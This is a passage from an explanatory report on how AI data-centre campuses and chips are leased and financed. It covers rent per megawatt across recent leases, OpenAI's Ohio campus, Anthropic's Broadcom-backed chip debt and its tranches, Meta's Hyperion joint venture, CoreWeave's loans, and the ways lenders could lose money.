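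The tenant is committed only to the base-term rent. It will renew if market rents have risen by more than the agreed 3% a year, and otherwise it can leave or negotiate a lower rent. The landlord is therefore most likely to get the renewal income when it could have charged another tenant more.

A lease may also give the tenant rights to future capacity. At Applied Digital's Polaris Forge 2 campus in North Dakota, a hyperscaler leased 200 MW and obtained a right of first refusal on another 800 MW, according to Fierce Network's *Applied Digital pens $5B AI factory lease with unnamed hyperscaler*. Such a right usually lets the tenant match a rival's offer before the landlord accepts it. The tenant doesn't have to lease the extra capacity, so a "1 GW campus" with this arrangement has 200 MW of signed demand.

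Rent usually starts when the landlord hands over a finished building, or a finished part of one. Until then, the landlord has to fund construction without rent.

Most large leases are triple-net, meaning the tenant pays operating costs, property taxes and insurance on top of the rent (The Next Web, *Hut 8 signs a 15-year, $9.8bn lease*). Hut 8 expects its new lease to bring in an average of $400 million a year after the costs it can't pass on. Over 18 years that equals the total rent of $7.2 billion, so Hut 8 expects the tenant to cover practically all of the running costs.

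Leases usually set a delivery date for each phase and a remedy if the landlord misses it, such as free rent, cash damages or, after a longer delay, a right to cancel. They also tend to excuse delays outside the landlord's control. Faisal (2026), in *Applied Digital Signs $5.4 Billion, 18-Year Hyperscaler Lease for 150 MW*, reports that delivery should begin in the first half of 2028, subject to construction milestones, utility arrangements and regulatory approvals. These are the most likely causes of delay, so the tenant may have little protection against them.

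Free rent covers only part of what a delay costs the tenant. The first year's rent in the Applied Digital lease is about $1.5 million per megawatt, assuming the 3% increase, or $130 million a month for a gigawatt. By the estimates in the power plants section, a month's delay costs the user of a gigawatt $260 million if it can postpone buying its chips and $920 million if the chips sit idle. A month of free rent for each month of delay would cover one-seventh to one-half of that loss. The right to cancel is also worth less during a shortage, because a replacement site could take years.

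Tenants can rarely end a lease early without paying most of the remaining rent. Applied Digital's 300 MW lease at Polaris Forge 3 is "take-or-pay" (Chowdhry, 2026, *Applied Digital*), so the tenant owes the rent even if it leaves the building empty. If a tenant stops paying, the landlord normally looks for a new one and claims any shortfall in rent from the old one. For example, if the tenant in Applied Digital's 18-year lease defaulted after nine years, with about $3.1 billion of rent remaining, and the landlord relet the building for 20% less, the claim would be about $600 million, plus the rent lost while the building stood empty.

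### Rent per megawatt

Three leases from November and December 2026 allow a comparison of rents. Bacudo (2026), in *Giga Energy signs USD $1 billion Texas data centre lease*, describes the smallest, which a site developer signed with an unnamed AI cloud company. The average rent is:

rent per megawatt per year = total rent ÷ (years × megawatts)

| Landlord | Capacity | Base term | Total rent | Rent per announced MW per year | Delivery |
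|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applied Digital | 150 MW of IT power | 18 years | $5.4 billion | $2.0 million | From first half of 2028 |
| Hut 8 | About 200 MW of utility power | 18 years | $7.2 billion | $2.0 million | Second quarter of 2027 |
| Giga Energy | 60 MW, type not stated | 10 years | About $1 billion | $1.7 million | Spring 2027 |

The rents at Applied Digital and Hut 8 look identical, but Applied Digital counts IT power and Hut 8 counts utility power, which also has to run the cooling. Hut 8 (2026) reported in July that its other contracts covered 949 MW of IT power on 1,330 MW of utility power, a ratio of 0.71. If the new site has the same ratio, it will have about 143 MW of IT power, and the rent is:

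$7.2 billion ÷ (18 × 143 MW) = $2.8 million per megawatt of IT power

Polaris Forge 3 has 300 MW of IT power on about 430 MW of utility power, which is almost the same ratio, and its rent works out to $2.9 million. Hut 8's tenant therefore pays about 40% more per megawatt of IT power than Applied Digital's tenant.

Part of the premium is probably for speed, since Hut 8's site already has its grid connection and should open about a year earlier. An extra $0.8 million per megawatt a year for 18 years totals $14 million, but is worth perhaps half that today because the payments are spread over so long. Opening a year sooner is worth $3 to 11 million per megawatt on the same estimates as before, so speed alone could justify the premium. The premium may also reflect credit risk, since Hut 8's tenant is an AI developer and probably more likely to default than Applied Digital's, an investment-grade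 hyperscaler. The two landlords may also supply different amounts of equipment.

The Giga Energy rent is harder to compare because the 60 MW could be IT power or utility power. If it is IT power, the rent of $1.7 million per megawatt is close to the $1.8 million that Applied Digital's tenant will pay on average over the first ten years, assuming the 3% increase. Much of the apparent gap with the 18-year leases would then come from averaging over fewer years of increases. If it is utility power, the rent is about $2.3 million per megawatt of IT power.

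Rents seem to be rising. Applied Digital's leases at Polaris Forge 2 in October 2025 and Polaris Forge 3 in May 2026 both averaged about $1.7 million a year per megawatt of IT power over 15 years. The first 15 years of its new November lease average $1.9 million, about 14% more. The sites differ, so this is only rough evidence. Investors liked the new terms, and Seyfferth (2026) reported in *Applied Digital vermietet Rechenzentrum für 5,4 Mrd. Dollar* that the company's shares jumped 23%.

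Some leases are much more expensive. SB Energy, the developer at Portsmouth, expects about $2.5 billion over 15 years from a Texas site called Cosmos, according to Four Points News' *SEC filings show that SB Energy is constructing a data center* (2026). The site has 50 MW of IT power, so this is about $3.3 million per megawatt a year. The price is weak evidence of the market rent because Cosmos is small and its tenant is an affiliate of SoftBank, which also backs SB Energy.

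At $2 million per megawatt a year, a gigawatt building rents for $2 billion a year, just under a quarter of the $8.5 billion annual cost of owning and running the whole data centre. Paying 40% more rent would raise that total by about 9%.

### OpenAI's lease in Ohio

On 17 August 2026, OpenAI signed 20-year leases with SB Energy for Portsmouth, which the companies call PORTS-Pike. Data Center Frontier's *PORTS-Pike Takes Shape as an 8-GW AI Infrastructure Model* points out that the leases cover about 8 GW of IT power, and that the 10 GW in many reports is the planned generation. There is probably one lease for each of the 17 planned buildings. Each building would then have about 470 MW of IT power, more than four times as much as one at Abilene.

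OpenAI has committed to the 20-year term and to using only Nvidia's chips at the site. It will start paying for each part only once SB Energy completes it, according to OpenAI (2026), so it would owe no rent on buildings SB Energy never finished.

Nvidia has promised up to $105 billion for the first 4.25 GW. The promise covers the value of the buildings if OpenAI defaults, rather than guaranteeing OpenAI's payments as early coverage reported (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia's $105bn Ohio guarantee covers buildings, not OpenAI*). Nvidia has an option to support the remaining 3.78 GW, nearly half of the campus, which has no guarantor yet. If Nvidia declines, OpenAI must find another guarantor (SiliconANGLE, 2026, *SoftBank’s SB Energy AI infrastructure unit files to go public*).

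The first 800 MW is due in 2028 and can mostly use existing transmission lines. The other 7.2 GW is due by the end of 2032 and needs new power plants and lines. Meeting that date would require adding about 1.8 GW a year from 2029, nearly one and a half times the present size of Colossus 2. The first gas plant, of about 2 GW, should start operating in stages from the third quarter of 2028, but its developer plans to begin construction only in early 2027.

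SB Energy has not yet opened a data centre. Quartr's *SB Energy (SBE) investor relations material* (2026), a summary of the company's November filing, lists all 8 GW of OpenAI's Ohio capacity as contracted but not under construction. Latitude Media's *Under the hood of SB Energy's IPO filing* (2026) quotes the company's warning that there is "no assurance" its projects will be finished on time or at all.

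SB Energy's accounts allow a rough estimate of the rent. It expects $430 billion from its data centre contracts, which cover 8.8 GW of IT power. Without Cosmos, and if the rest all last 20 years, that is:

$427.5 billion ÷ (20 × 8,753 MW) = $2.4 million per megawatt a year

At that rate, OpenAI would pay SB Energy about $20 billion a year for the finished Ohio campus. This excludes chips, because SB Energy's customers provide their own servers. At Epoch AI's $26 billion per gigawatt, equipping 8 GW once would cost about $208 billion, which fits the "hundreds of billions" that Deutscher (2026) reports in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*. OpenAI will have to pay for these chips itself or find a partner to own them, as Oracle does at Abilene.

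A headline rent can also overstate what a tenant pays. When OpenAI leased another SB Energy campus, in Milam County, Texas, it received warrants, or rights to buy the landlord's shares at a set price. They were worth $3.6 billion when SB Energy issued them in January 2026 and $5.5 billion by the end of June. SB Energy will treat their cost as a discount on the rent once the leases begin, according to w.media's *SoftBank’s AI infrastructure firm SB Energy files to go public on Nasdaq*. Spread over 753 MW and 20 years, $3.6 billion is about $240,000 per megawatt a year, or a tenth of the estimated rent. OpenAI may not receive the full $3.6 billion, because some of the warrants depend on SB Energy reaching a certain market value.

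### Leases that have not begun

A tenant that signs a lease for a future building reports almost nothing on its balance sheet until the landlord makes the building available. American accounting rules then require it to record a liability, equal to the present value of the future rent, and an asset for the right to use the building. Before that, the lease appears only in the notes to the accounts. *Leases Not Yet Commenced* (Sean, 2026) puts the total in the notes of Microsoft, Meta, Alphabet, Amazon and Oracle at about $1.3 trillion.

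The tenant in Applied Digital's 18-year lease has committed to $5.4 billion, but it will record no liability on its balance sheet until delivery in 2028. If it discounts the payments at 6% a year, with rent starting at $231 million and rising 3% a year, the liability will be about $3.1 billion. The calculation excludes renewal years unless the tenant is reasonably certain to renew.

Oracle had $288 billion of future lease commitments at 31 August 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Oracle Reports $288 Billion in Future Lease Commitments Amid Cash Flow Gap*, up from $248 billion nine months earlier. Almost all of the $248 billion was for data centres and cloud capacity. At the earlier date, Oracle had only $16.3 billion of long-term operating lease liabilities on its balance sheet, about a fifteenth of the commitments disclosed in its notes.

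The rule is reasonable, since Oracle owes no rent on an unfinished building. But Oracle can't easily withdraw once a landlord delivers the building, so judging how much it owes requires both the notes and the balance sheet. The two figures can't be added directly, because commitments in the notes are normally totals of future payments, while liabilities on the balance sheet are discounted. If Oracle's $288 billion were discounted in the same proportion as in the Applied Digital example, it would be worth about $165 billion.

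Signed leases make landlords look larger than they are. SB Energy reported a contract backlog of $439 billion, but its revenue in the first half of 2026 was only $139 million, almost all from energy projects.

The unstarted leases also give a rough idea of how much data-centre capacity is on the way. At $2 million per megawatt a year for 17 years, a gigawatt of IT power costs $34 billion in rent, so the $1.3 trillion in commitments would pay for about 38 GW. That is nearly twice the 20.4 GW in Epoch AI's count of existing AI data centres. The true figure is probably lower, because some of the commitments are for cloud capacity or property other than data centres, and some of the buildings may never open.

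## How the construction and the chips are financed

The simplest way to pay for a campus is with cash from the owner's existing business, and hyperscalers mostly built their data centres that way. When cash ran short, they sold bonds, which are loans that investors can buy and trade in small pieces. The whole company must repay these bonds, so buyers don't need to study any one campus. Even if the campus failed, Microsoft would repay them from its software sales, or Meta from its advertising.

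### When hyperscalers run short of cash

Operating cash flow is the cash a company's business generates before any investment. Capital expenditure, or capex, is what it spends on buildings and equipment, and free cash flow is what remains. In June 2026 Epoch AI fitted growth trends to three years of accounts from Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta and Oracle. Their combined capex was growing by about 70% a year and their operating cash flow by about 23%. At those rates, a company that spends half its operating cash flow on capex would be spending all of it in just over two years, leaving no free cash flow.

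For the five companies together, the two lines crossed around the third quarter of 2026. On trend, Oracle's lines had already crossed, Amazon's were crossing at the time, and Alphabet's would cross in early 2027, Meta's in late 2027 and Microsoft's in late 2028.

Epoch AI's projected date depends on its method. Starting the cash flow trend in a different quarter can move the date anywhere from the second to the fourth quarter of 2026, and adjusting for seasonality delays it by about three months. Epoch AI also didn't model whether AI spending will raise future cash flow. Free cash flow is clearly falling, though. The Next Web (2026) reported that Amazon's fell to $1.2 billion in the year to March, from about $26 billion a year earlier, even though its operating cash flow rose by 30%. It also reported that Alphabet and Meta had negative free cash flow by October, sooner than the trend implied.

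All five companies remain profitable, because accounting rules spread the cost of a building or chip over its useful life. But to keep increasing capital spending, they have to use savings, borrow or sell shares. Axios' *Wall Street is raining unprecedented cash on the hyperscalers* (2026) reports that the five had raised $255 billion in new debt and shares by June, more than twice the total for all of 2025. FactSet (2026) also lists large leases as a source of financing.

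### How a lease becomes a loan

Most landlords and AI developers can't borrow tens of billions of dollars on their own credit, so they use project finance. Lenders fund a single project and rely on its income for repayment.

The developer starts by creating a special purpose vehicle (SPV), a company that exists only for this deal. The SPV owns the building and holds the signed lease. It borrows money, pays the contractors and, once the building opens, uses the rent to pay interest and repay the loan. Its owner also puts in some money, called equity, and gets only what is left after the lenders are paid.

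Holding the building, its lease and its debt in a separate company protects both the lenders and the developer. The lenders have first claim on the building and its rent, which the developer's other creditors can't easily reach. If the project fails, the developer usually loses only its equity and whatever it owes under other commitments, such as a promise to finish the building.

The lease largely determines how much the SPV can borrow. Lenders want the rent to exceed the loan payments by a margin, called the cover ratio. With equal yearly payments, an interest rate i and a loan that lasts n years:

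loan = (yearly rent ÷ cover ratio) × [1 − (1 + i)⁻ⁿ] ÷ i

Suppose a building with 100 MW of IT power rents for $200 million a year, and lenders charge 7.75% interest and require rent to be 1.3 times the loan payments. A 15-year lease would support a loan of about $1.34 billion, and a ten-year lease about $1.04 billion. At $12 billion per gigawatt, construction costs about $1.2 billion, so the loan on the longer lease could cover the whole building, while the owner would have to fund part of the cost with the shorter one. If lenders doubted the tenant's credit and charged 10%, the 15-year lease would support only $1.17 billion.

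### Anthropic's chip financing

Chips can also be the asset in such a deal. Anthropic announced plans in November 2025 to invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure, when its annualised revenue (the latest month's sales multiplied by 12) was under $9 billion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind the plan, $34.5 billion of it for chips.

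The chips are Google's tensor processing units (TPUs), which the chip company Broadcom helps design and sells in complete racks. The investment firms Apollo and Blackstone led the lending with a group of banks. Apollo (2026) announced the deal in June, for more than 1 GW of computing at sites run by the neocloud Fluidstack. The financing works like this:

1. Anthropic commits to lease the racks for five years.
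2. An SPV called AI XPV Platform borrows from investors. Its owner adds about $800 million of equity.
3. As racks arrive, the lenders release money in about 16 stages over a little more than a year, and the SPV buys the racks. It should have drawn around $24 billion by summer 2027.
4. Anthropic's lease payments cover the interest and repay the debt.
5. If Anthropic stops paying, the SPV's lenders have a claim on the racks, and Broadcom covers part of any shortfall.

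The lenders release the loan in stages averaging $2.2 billion each, which keeps the amount lent in line with the equipment that secures it. If Anthropic defaulted in the first few months, the lenders would have paid only for racks already delivered.

Cape Fear Advisors points out in *Anthropic, the financing before the filing* that the arrangement also keeps the SPV's debt off Anthropic's balance sheet. Anthropic still owes the lease payments, and Broadcom records the guarantee in its accounts. Broadcom's filing identifies Anthropic only as "a customer".

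#### The three tranches

The SPV's debt has three tranches, each with its own interest rate and place in the order of repayment. The last column assumes that US Treasury bonds yield 4%.

| Tranche | Size | Interest rate | Broadcom's backstop | Yearly interest when fully drawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 (senior) | $6 billion | 1 point above Treasuries | Yes | $0.30 billion |
| A2 (senior) | $24 billion | 5.75% | Yes | $1.38 billion |
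| B (junior) | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | No | $0.38 billion |
| Total | $34.5 billion | About 6% | | $2.06 billion |

Banks bought the A1 notes, and investors in asset-backed debt bought the A2 notes, according to The Paypers' *Apollo and Blackstone close USD 35 billion chip financing deal for Anthropic*. Communications Today reported that the original lenders sold roughly half of the total to other investors.

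Interest is the smaller part of Anthropic's payments. Chips lose value quickly, so lenders want their money back within a few years. Repaying $34.5 billion in five equal yearly payments at 6% would cost $8.2 billion a year, four times the interest alone. The payments could be somewhat lower if the lenders expect the chips to still be worth something after five years.

#### Who loses what after a default

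Broadcom's quarterly report, *Form 10-Q* (2026), puts the company's maximum exposure at $29 billion. The figure rises as the racks arrive and falls as Anthropic pays. After a default, Broadcom can either take over the lease, paying Anthropic's rent and finding another use for the racks, or arrange a sale. Money from a sale goes first to the A1 and A2 investors, then to the B investors, and last to the SPV's owner. If the sale doesn't cover what the A1 and A2 investors are owed, Broadcom pays them the difference, up to its limit.

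The table shows the losses if Anthropic defaulted with the whole loan drawn and nothing repaid. That is worse than any likely case, because Anthropic will have made many payments before the last racks arrive. The table leaves out unpaid interest and selling costs.

| Racks sell for | Broadcom pays | A1 and A2 lose | B loses | SPV's owner loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $32 billion | Nothing | Nothing | $2.5 billion | $0.8 billion |
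| $20 billion | $10 billion | Nothing | $4.5 billion | $0.8 billion |
| $5 billion | $25 billion | Nothing | $4.5 billion | $0.8 billion |
| Nothing | $29 billion | $1 billion | $4.5 billion | $0.8 billion |

The senior investors are therefore lending mainly on Broadcom's credit, while the B investors are relying on Anthropic's credit and the resale value of the racks. Nobody outside the deal knows that value. Cape Fear Advisors found no estimate in the companies' filings, and few companies other than Google and Anthropic run large numbers of TPUs.

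Broadcom could probably pay the full $29 billion under its guarantee, but doing so would strain its finances. It had $19.6 billion of cash in May 2026 and was generating about $10.5 billion a quarter from operations, so the maximum payment equals about eight months of operating cash flow. Campbell and Pau, reporters at The Information, called the guarantee a risky way to increase demand for Broadcom's chips, since Broadcom is less wealthy than Nvidia, which has used similar methods.

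#### What the backstop is worth

The A2 investors accepted 5.75%, while the B investors wanted 8.5%. The 2.75-point gap comes to $660 million a year on A2's $24 billion. Epoch AI treats this gap as an upper bound on the value of Broadcom's backstop, because A2 also gets paid before B, and investors would accept a lower rate for that seniority even without Broadcom. If they had asked 7% for a senior tranche with no backstop, the backstop would account for only 1.25 points, or $300 million a year.

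The bound applies to the difference in price between these two tranches, and the backstop may have been worth more than that to Anthropic. Investors bought only $4.5 billion of debt at 8.5% without a guarantee. They might have demanded a much higher rate to lend another $30 billion that way, or refused. The B investors may also benefit a little from Broadcom's involvement, because the rent would keep coming if Broadcom took over the lease. If they do, the rate on a loan with no help from Broadcom would be above 8.5%.

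### The five Fluidstack sites

Before construction began, project companies at five sites borrowed about $15.2 billion to build data centres with 1,428 MW of IT power. Fluidstack will rent this capacity and supply it to Anthropic.

The table divides each site's debt by its IT power and compares the interest with a rent of $2 million per megawatt a year, roughly the level of recent leases. It applies Lake Mariner's interest rate of 7.75% to every site, so the last two columns are estimates.

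| Site | Developer | IT power (MW) | Debt ($ billion) | Debt per MW ($ million) | Yearly interest per MW ($ million) | Interest as share of rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lake Mariner | TeraWulf | 378 | 3.20 | 8.5 | 0.66 | 33% |
| Barber Lake | Cipher | 207 | 1.73 | 8.4 | 0.65 | 32% |
| Abernathy | Fluidstack joint venture | 168 | 1.30 | 7.7 | 0.60 | 30% |
| River Bend | Hut 8 | 245 | 3.25 | 13.3 | 1.03 | 51% |
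| Meridian Arc | Next Frontier and Fluidstack | 430 | 5.70 | 13.3 | 1.03 | 51% |
| Total | | 1,428 | 15.18 | 10.6 | 0.82 | 41% |

Across the five sites, interest would take about $1.2 billion of the $2.9 billion in yearly rent. If rent were $1.7 million per megawatt a year, closer to what landlords were getting in late 2025, interest would take 48% of it. A newer lease suggests a wider margin. TeraWulf agreed in July to rent a Kentucky campus to Anthropic for about $19 billion over 20 years. Cape Fear Advisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, gives the size of the campus as roughly 401 MW. If that figure is IT power, the average rent is $2.4 million per megawatt a year.

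The owners of Lake Mariner, Barber Lake and Abernathy borrowed about $8 million per megawatt, two-thirds of Epoch AI's $12 million estimate of construction costs, so they must have found the rest elsewhere. River Bend and Meridian Arc borrowed more than $12 million per megawatt, perhaps because their buildings cost more than average or because the loans include interest due before the rent starts. Repaying $13.3 million per megawatt at 7.75% would take $1.95 million a year over ten years, which is nearly all the rent, or $1.5 million a year over 15 years. The two projects therefore need either a long lease or a new loan when the first one falls due.

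The chip loan and the building loans are consistent with each other. If the racks fill all five sites, they cost about $25 billion per gigawatt, close to the $26 billion in Epoch AI's model. The chip payments, rent and electricity add up to about $12 billion a year for 1.43 GW, matching the model's prediction.

#### Google's support for the rent

At Lake Mariner, Fluidstack signed a ten-year lease with two options to extend it by five years. It starts paying rent as TeraWulf delivers each building. If Fluidstack stops paying, Google can either pay the missing rent and take over the lease, or make a termination payment that goes towards the debt. Google benefits because the buildings will hold its chips and because it received rights to buy TeraWulf shares.

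Google's promise for each building takes effect only when that building's lease begins. Until then, the lenders depend on TeraWulf, a much smaller company, to finish the buildings as it has committed to do. If TeraWulf finished late, there would be no rent for Google to guarantee. Epoch AI thinks this risk, together with the limits on Google's support, explains why the Lake Mariner debt pays 7.75%, two percentage points more than the A2 chip notes, even though Google is financially stronger than Broadcom. All of the Lake Mariner debt has Google's support, so there is no unsupported portion to compare its rate with, as there is for the chips.

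The other sites have similar protection, though the terms vary. Google may also extend it to a 1.6 GW campus in Hubbard, Texas. Park (2026), in *Anthropic Can’t Self-Fund Infrastructure Despite a $965 Billion Valuation*, summarised July press reports of a $15 billion package under negotiation, in which Google would guarantee the campus's lease and power payments in return for an expected 20% of the project.

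### Two other structures

#### Meta's Hyperion

Meta is financing Hyperion, its Louisiana campus, through a joint venture formed in October 2025 with funds run by the investment firm Blue Owl, though it could have sold ordinary bonds instead. The funds own 80% of the venture and Meta owns 20%. The venture is to spend about $27 billion on buildings, power and cooling, which would pay for about 2.25 GW of IT power at $12 billion per gigawatt. Meta rents the campus back and installs its own chips.

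Meta's first leases last only four years, with options to renew. A lender would normally hesitate to fund a building on four years of rent, so Meta gave a residual value guarantee covering the first 16 years of operation. If Meta leaves and the campus is worth less than an agreed amount, Meta pays the difference, up to a cap. For example, if the agreed amount were $20 billion and the campus were worth $12 billion, Meta would owe up to $8 billion.

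Broadcom's backstop is similar in form to Meta's, but Broadcom is a supplier covering for a customer with a short financial record, whereas Meta is covering for itself. Investors therefore treat the Hyperion debt as close to Meta's own. The bonds that paid for Hyperion, nicknamed "Beignet" bonds, trade at about the same level as Meta's corporate debt, according to 董's *标杆“芯片融资”交易*, a Chinese report on the Anthropic deal.

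The arrangement appeals to Meta because the company can leave after four years if it needs less computing, and because its balance sheet shows a much smaller liability than a 16-year lease would create. The cost of leaving depends on what the campus is worth then.

#### CoreWeave's loans

CoreWeave has borrowed against Nvidia chips since 2023, usually with no supplier guaranteeing the debt. After signing a contract to supply computing to a customer, it places the contract and the chips in a subsidiary. The subsidiary borrows in stages to buy the chips and repays the loan from the customer's payments, and the remainder goes to CoreWeave. In July 2025, CoreWeave borrowed $2.6 billion this way for a contract with OpenAI, at an interest rate four percentage points above a benchmark overnight rate.

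Lenders rely on the customer's contract to repay them before the chips lose too much value. Suppose a neocloud borrows $2.6 billion at 9% for five years, enough to equip 100 MW at Epoch AI's prices. The loan payments are about $670 million a year. At the rate Microsoft pays Nebius, the computing brings in $1.16 billion a year. After the building's rent and electricity, about $900 million is left, which is 1.35 times the loan payments.

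If the customer defaulted after two years, the neocloud would still owe about $1.7 billion, or 65% of what the chips cost. It could keep up its debt payments if it found a new customer at a price no more than 20% lower. Anthropic's B investors are in a similar position, though a much larger senior loan is repaid before they are. CoreWeave's general bondholders are worse off, because the lenders to each subsidiary have first claim on its chips and contract. Yields above 16% on some of those bonds reflect this.

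### Is money the limit?

Epoch AI concludes from the Anthropic deals that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of computing. Its argument has four premises:

1. Institutional investors will lend against an AI developer's long-term promise to pay.
2. Established suppliers that profit from the sale will take on enough of the risk to make very large loans affordable.
3. AI developers' revenue is growing quickly enough to support larger commitments.
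4. Lenders will grow more comfortable as the first deals perform, so later ones can be larger and cheaper.

The evidence that investors are willing to lend is the nearly $50 billion raised, particularly the $4.5 billion with no guarantee. Epoch AI considers this a good test because investors assembled much of the financing in early 2026, before Anthropic's revenue rose sharply. This is truer of the buildings than of the chips. Lenders completed the $34.5 billion chip loan, about 70% of the total, in June, when Anthropic's annualised revenue had already passed $47 billion. Negotiations began earlier, but the lenders could see the growth before they committed. The financing that shows they will fund a small company's future growth is therefore closer to $15 billion, and Google supported that.

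Lenders are taking more of Anthropic's risk directly in a second chip deal, from October 2026. KSL's *Wall Street banks, Blackstone line up $63 billion* reported that another special-purpose vehicle will borrow $63 billion to buy Broadcom equipment for Anthropic. About $43.5 billion of this is senior debt with Broadcom's support. The remaining $19.5 billion, or 31% of the total, has no guarantee, compared with 13% in the June deal.

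The supply of guarantees looks like the weaker point. In the October deal, Broadcom promises to cover the gap between 72.5% of the unpaid lease payments and what the racks sell for. If Anthropic still owed $40 billion and the racks sold for $15 billion, Broadcom would pay $14 billion. Across the two deals, Broadcom now supports about $73.5 billion of senior debt, equal to a year and three-quarters of its operating cash flow at the spring 2026 rate. It has also agreed to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion in convertible notes to help pay for a $125.2 billion five-year commitment to lease TPUs, according to KSL's *Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips*. The credit rating agency Moody's warned that several such deals in a short period would increase the risk to Broadcom.

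Epoch AI cited a rise in Anthropic's revenue from about $9 billion to $47 billion in five months, and OpenAI revenue of $25 billion in February. Dina (2026), in *Broadcom seeks $60bn of debt for Anthropic's chips*, put Anthropic's revenue at $65 billion by the end of July. The TPU lease commitment averages $25 billion a year, about 39% of that. But revenue also has to cover other costs, and Anthropic made a net loss of almost $42 billion in 2025, though some of that may be accounting charges. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's revenue had doubled to about $50 billion by the end of November but had hardly grown in the previous two months.

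The expectation that later deals will be cheaper has been the least accurate so far. The October deal was nearly twice the size of the first and cost more. *630亿美元，史上最大规模AI基建融资* (董, 2026), which draws on The Wall Street Journal and Bloomberg, reports that some banks considered leaving the deal because they thought the pay too low for the risk. Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, kept them in over a final weekend by agreeing to higher interest rates and stronger protection against losses.

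Borrowers with less support have had more trouble. Morgan Stanley roughly doubled the yield on about $300 million of bonds for a Kansas City data centre run by the neocloud Lambda and still found few buyers. Gardizy reported in *OpenAI's AI Chip Deal With Broadcom Hits $18 Billion Financing Snag* that OpenAI's chip deal with Broadcom had run into an $18 billion financing problem.

The planned scale is also a problem for the fourth premise. Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone want their platform to fund more than 20 GW by the end of 2028. At $26 billion per gigawatt, the equipment alone would cost $520 billion, more than the worldwide total of $455 billion in AI-related financing by late October 2026. If Broadcom had to guarantee 70% of the equipment cost, as in the October deal, its guarantees would total about $360 billion, less whatever customers had repaid by then. To avoid this, lenders would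 have to accept far more debt without a guarantee, or other suppliers would have to share the guarantees.

Epoch AI's conclusion still holds for the period it covers. Anthropic got the money for both deals, and the second will pay for chips that start arriving in 2027. For a developer with fast-growing revenue and a supplier willing to back it, tighter credit has so far meant higher interest rates rather than fewer chips. The conclusion is less well supported for neoclouds without a strong guarantor, and for 2028 onwards. The next large test comes as early as the first quarter of 2027, when the banks plan to sell about $21 billion of the October debt to bond investors.

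## How the debt could go bad

A lender to an AI campus loses money only if two things happen together. The borrower has to stop paying, and the building or chips that secure the loan have to be worth less than the remaining debt. A supplier's guarantee, if there is one, reduces the loss:

loss = remaining debt − resale value − guarantee payment

A slump in demand for AI could cut off the tenant's cash, push down the price of its chips and weaken its guarantor at the same time.

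### Tenants that can't pay

AI developers pay for computing partly with investors' money. OpenAI had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). It therefore spent about $2 for every $1 it took in. Anthropic's draft listing documents show more than $500 billion of computing and infrastructure commitments, according to 董's *银行撤退、债券折价，AI建设潮的钱不好借了*, a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information. That is nearly eight years of revenue at Anthropic's July rate.

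Both companies are betting that revenue will grow enough to cover their bills by the time they fall due. Until it does, either could run short of cash if investors stopped buying its shares and debt, even if it kept all its customers.

### Chips that lose value faster than the loan shrinks

Suppose a lender pays the full $26 billion for the computing equipment in a 1 GW data centre, and the borrower repays it at 6% interest in five yearly payments of $6.2 billion. The table compares the remaining debt with the chips' value if that value falls by 20% or 40% a year. Both rates are assumptions, because resale prices for chips in such quantities are hard to find. Figures are in billions of dollars.

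| End of year | Remaining debt | Chips' value (−20% a year) | Shortfall | Chips' value (−40% a year) | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.4 | 20.8 | 0.6 | 15.6 | 5.8 |
| 2 | 16.5 | 16.6 | None | 9.4 | 7.1 |
| 3 | 11.3 | 13.3 | None | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| 4 | 5.8 | 10.7 | None | 3.4 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 0 | 8.5 | None | 2.0 | None |

If the chips lose 20% of their value a year, the lenders are slightly exposed in the first year and then safe. If the chips lose 40% a year, the lenders are exposed until the last payment, and a default at the end of year two would leave 43% of the debt uncovered. Under the terms of its October guarantee, and if rent equals the loan payments, Broadcom would pay about $4 billion of the $7.1 billion shortfall and the lenders would lose about $3 billion.

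A lender that wanted the chips to be worth at least the outstanding loan at the end of every year, even if their value fell 40% annually, could advance only about half of the purchase price. In Anthropic's June chip deal, debt paid for nearly all of the purchase price.

It is uncertain how fast the chips will actually lose value. Shaping Tomorrow's *Off the Books* (2026) gives AI hardware a useful life of four to six years. If the chips' value fell in a straight line to zero over six years, they would cover this loan at the end of every year, but over four years they would fall short at every year-end until the loan was repaid. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report July 2026* (2026) describes the evidence as mixed, because shortages keep old chips in demand while rapid improvements in new ones could shorten their lives.

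### Buildings that open late or lose their tenant

If a gigawatt building opens late, interest on a $12 billion loan at 7.75% costs about $78 million for each month without rent.

Who bears that cost depends on the lease. This autumn Oracle sent the developer of its New Mexico campus a force majeure notice because the power was late, claiming that events outside its control excused it from its obligations. The campus has $18 billion of loans. People familiar with the loans told The Information that Oracle would owe the rent even if the power never came, but a banker expected some lenders to ask for stronger protection in future, as 董 recounts.

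A lease shorter than the loan creates a different risk. If the owner of that $12 billion building repays its loan in equal payments over 15 years and the tenant leaves after ten, about $5.5 billion is still outstanding. The owner then needs a new tenant or a new lender. If the rent was $2 billion a year, the owner could accept 31% less from the next tenant and still make its annual loan payments of $1.38 billion. Building loans therefore leave more room for error than chip loans, provided the building can hold the chips in use by then. The Bank of England warned that frontier data centres could become outdated quickly if they can't hold newer chips.

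### Suppliers that guarantee their own customers

When a chip supplier guarantees or funds a customer's purchases, its sales depend partly on its own money. Analysts call this circular financing. *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks*, an International Monetary Fund article (Vamvakidis and Wu, 2026), reviewed 14 such deals since 2023. The deals involved about $300 billion of equity and $650 billion of debt, in exchange for $1.4 trillion of promised future revenue.

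These deals are safe if users eventually pay enough for AI to cover the commitments. If they don't, the supplier loses sales in the same months that it has to honour its guarantees. Nvidia would face this at Portsmouth, though it would already have been paid for the chips it had delivered.

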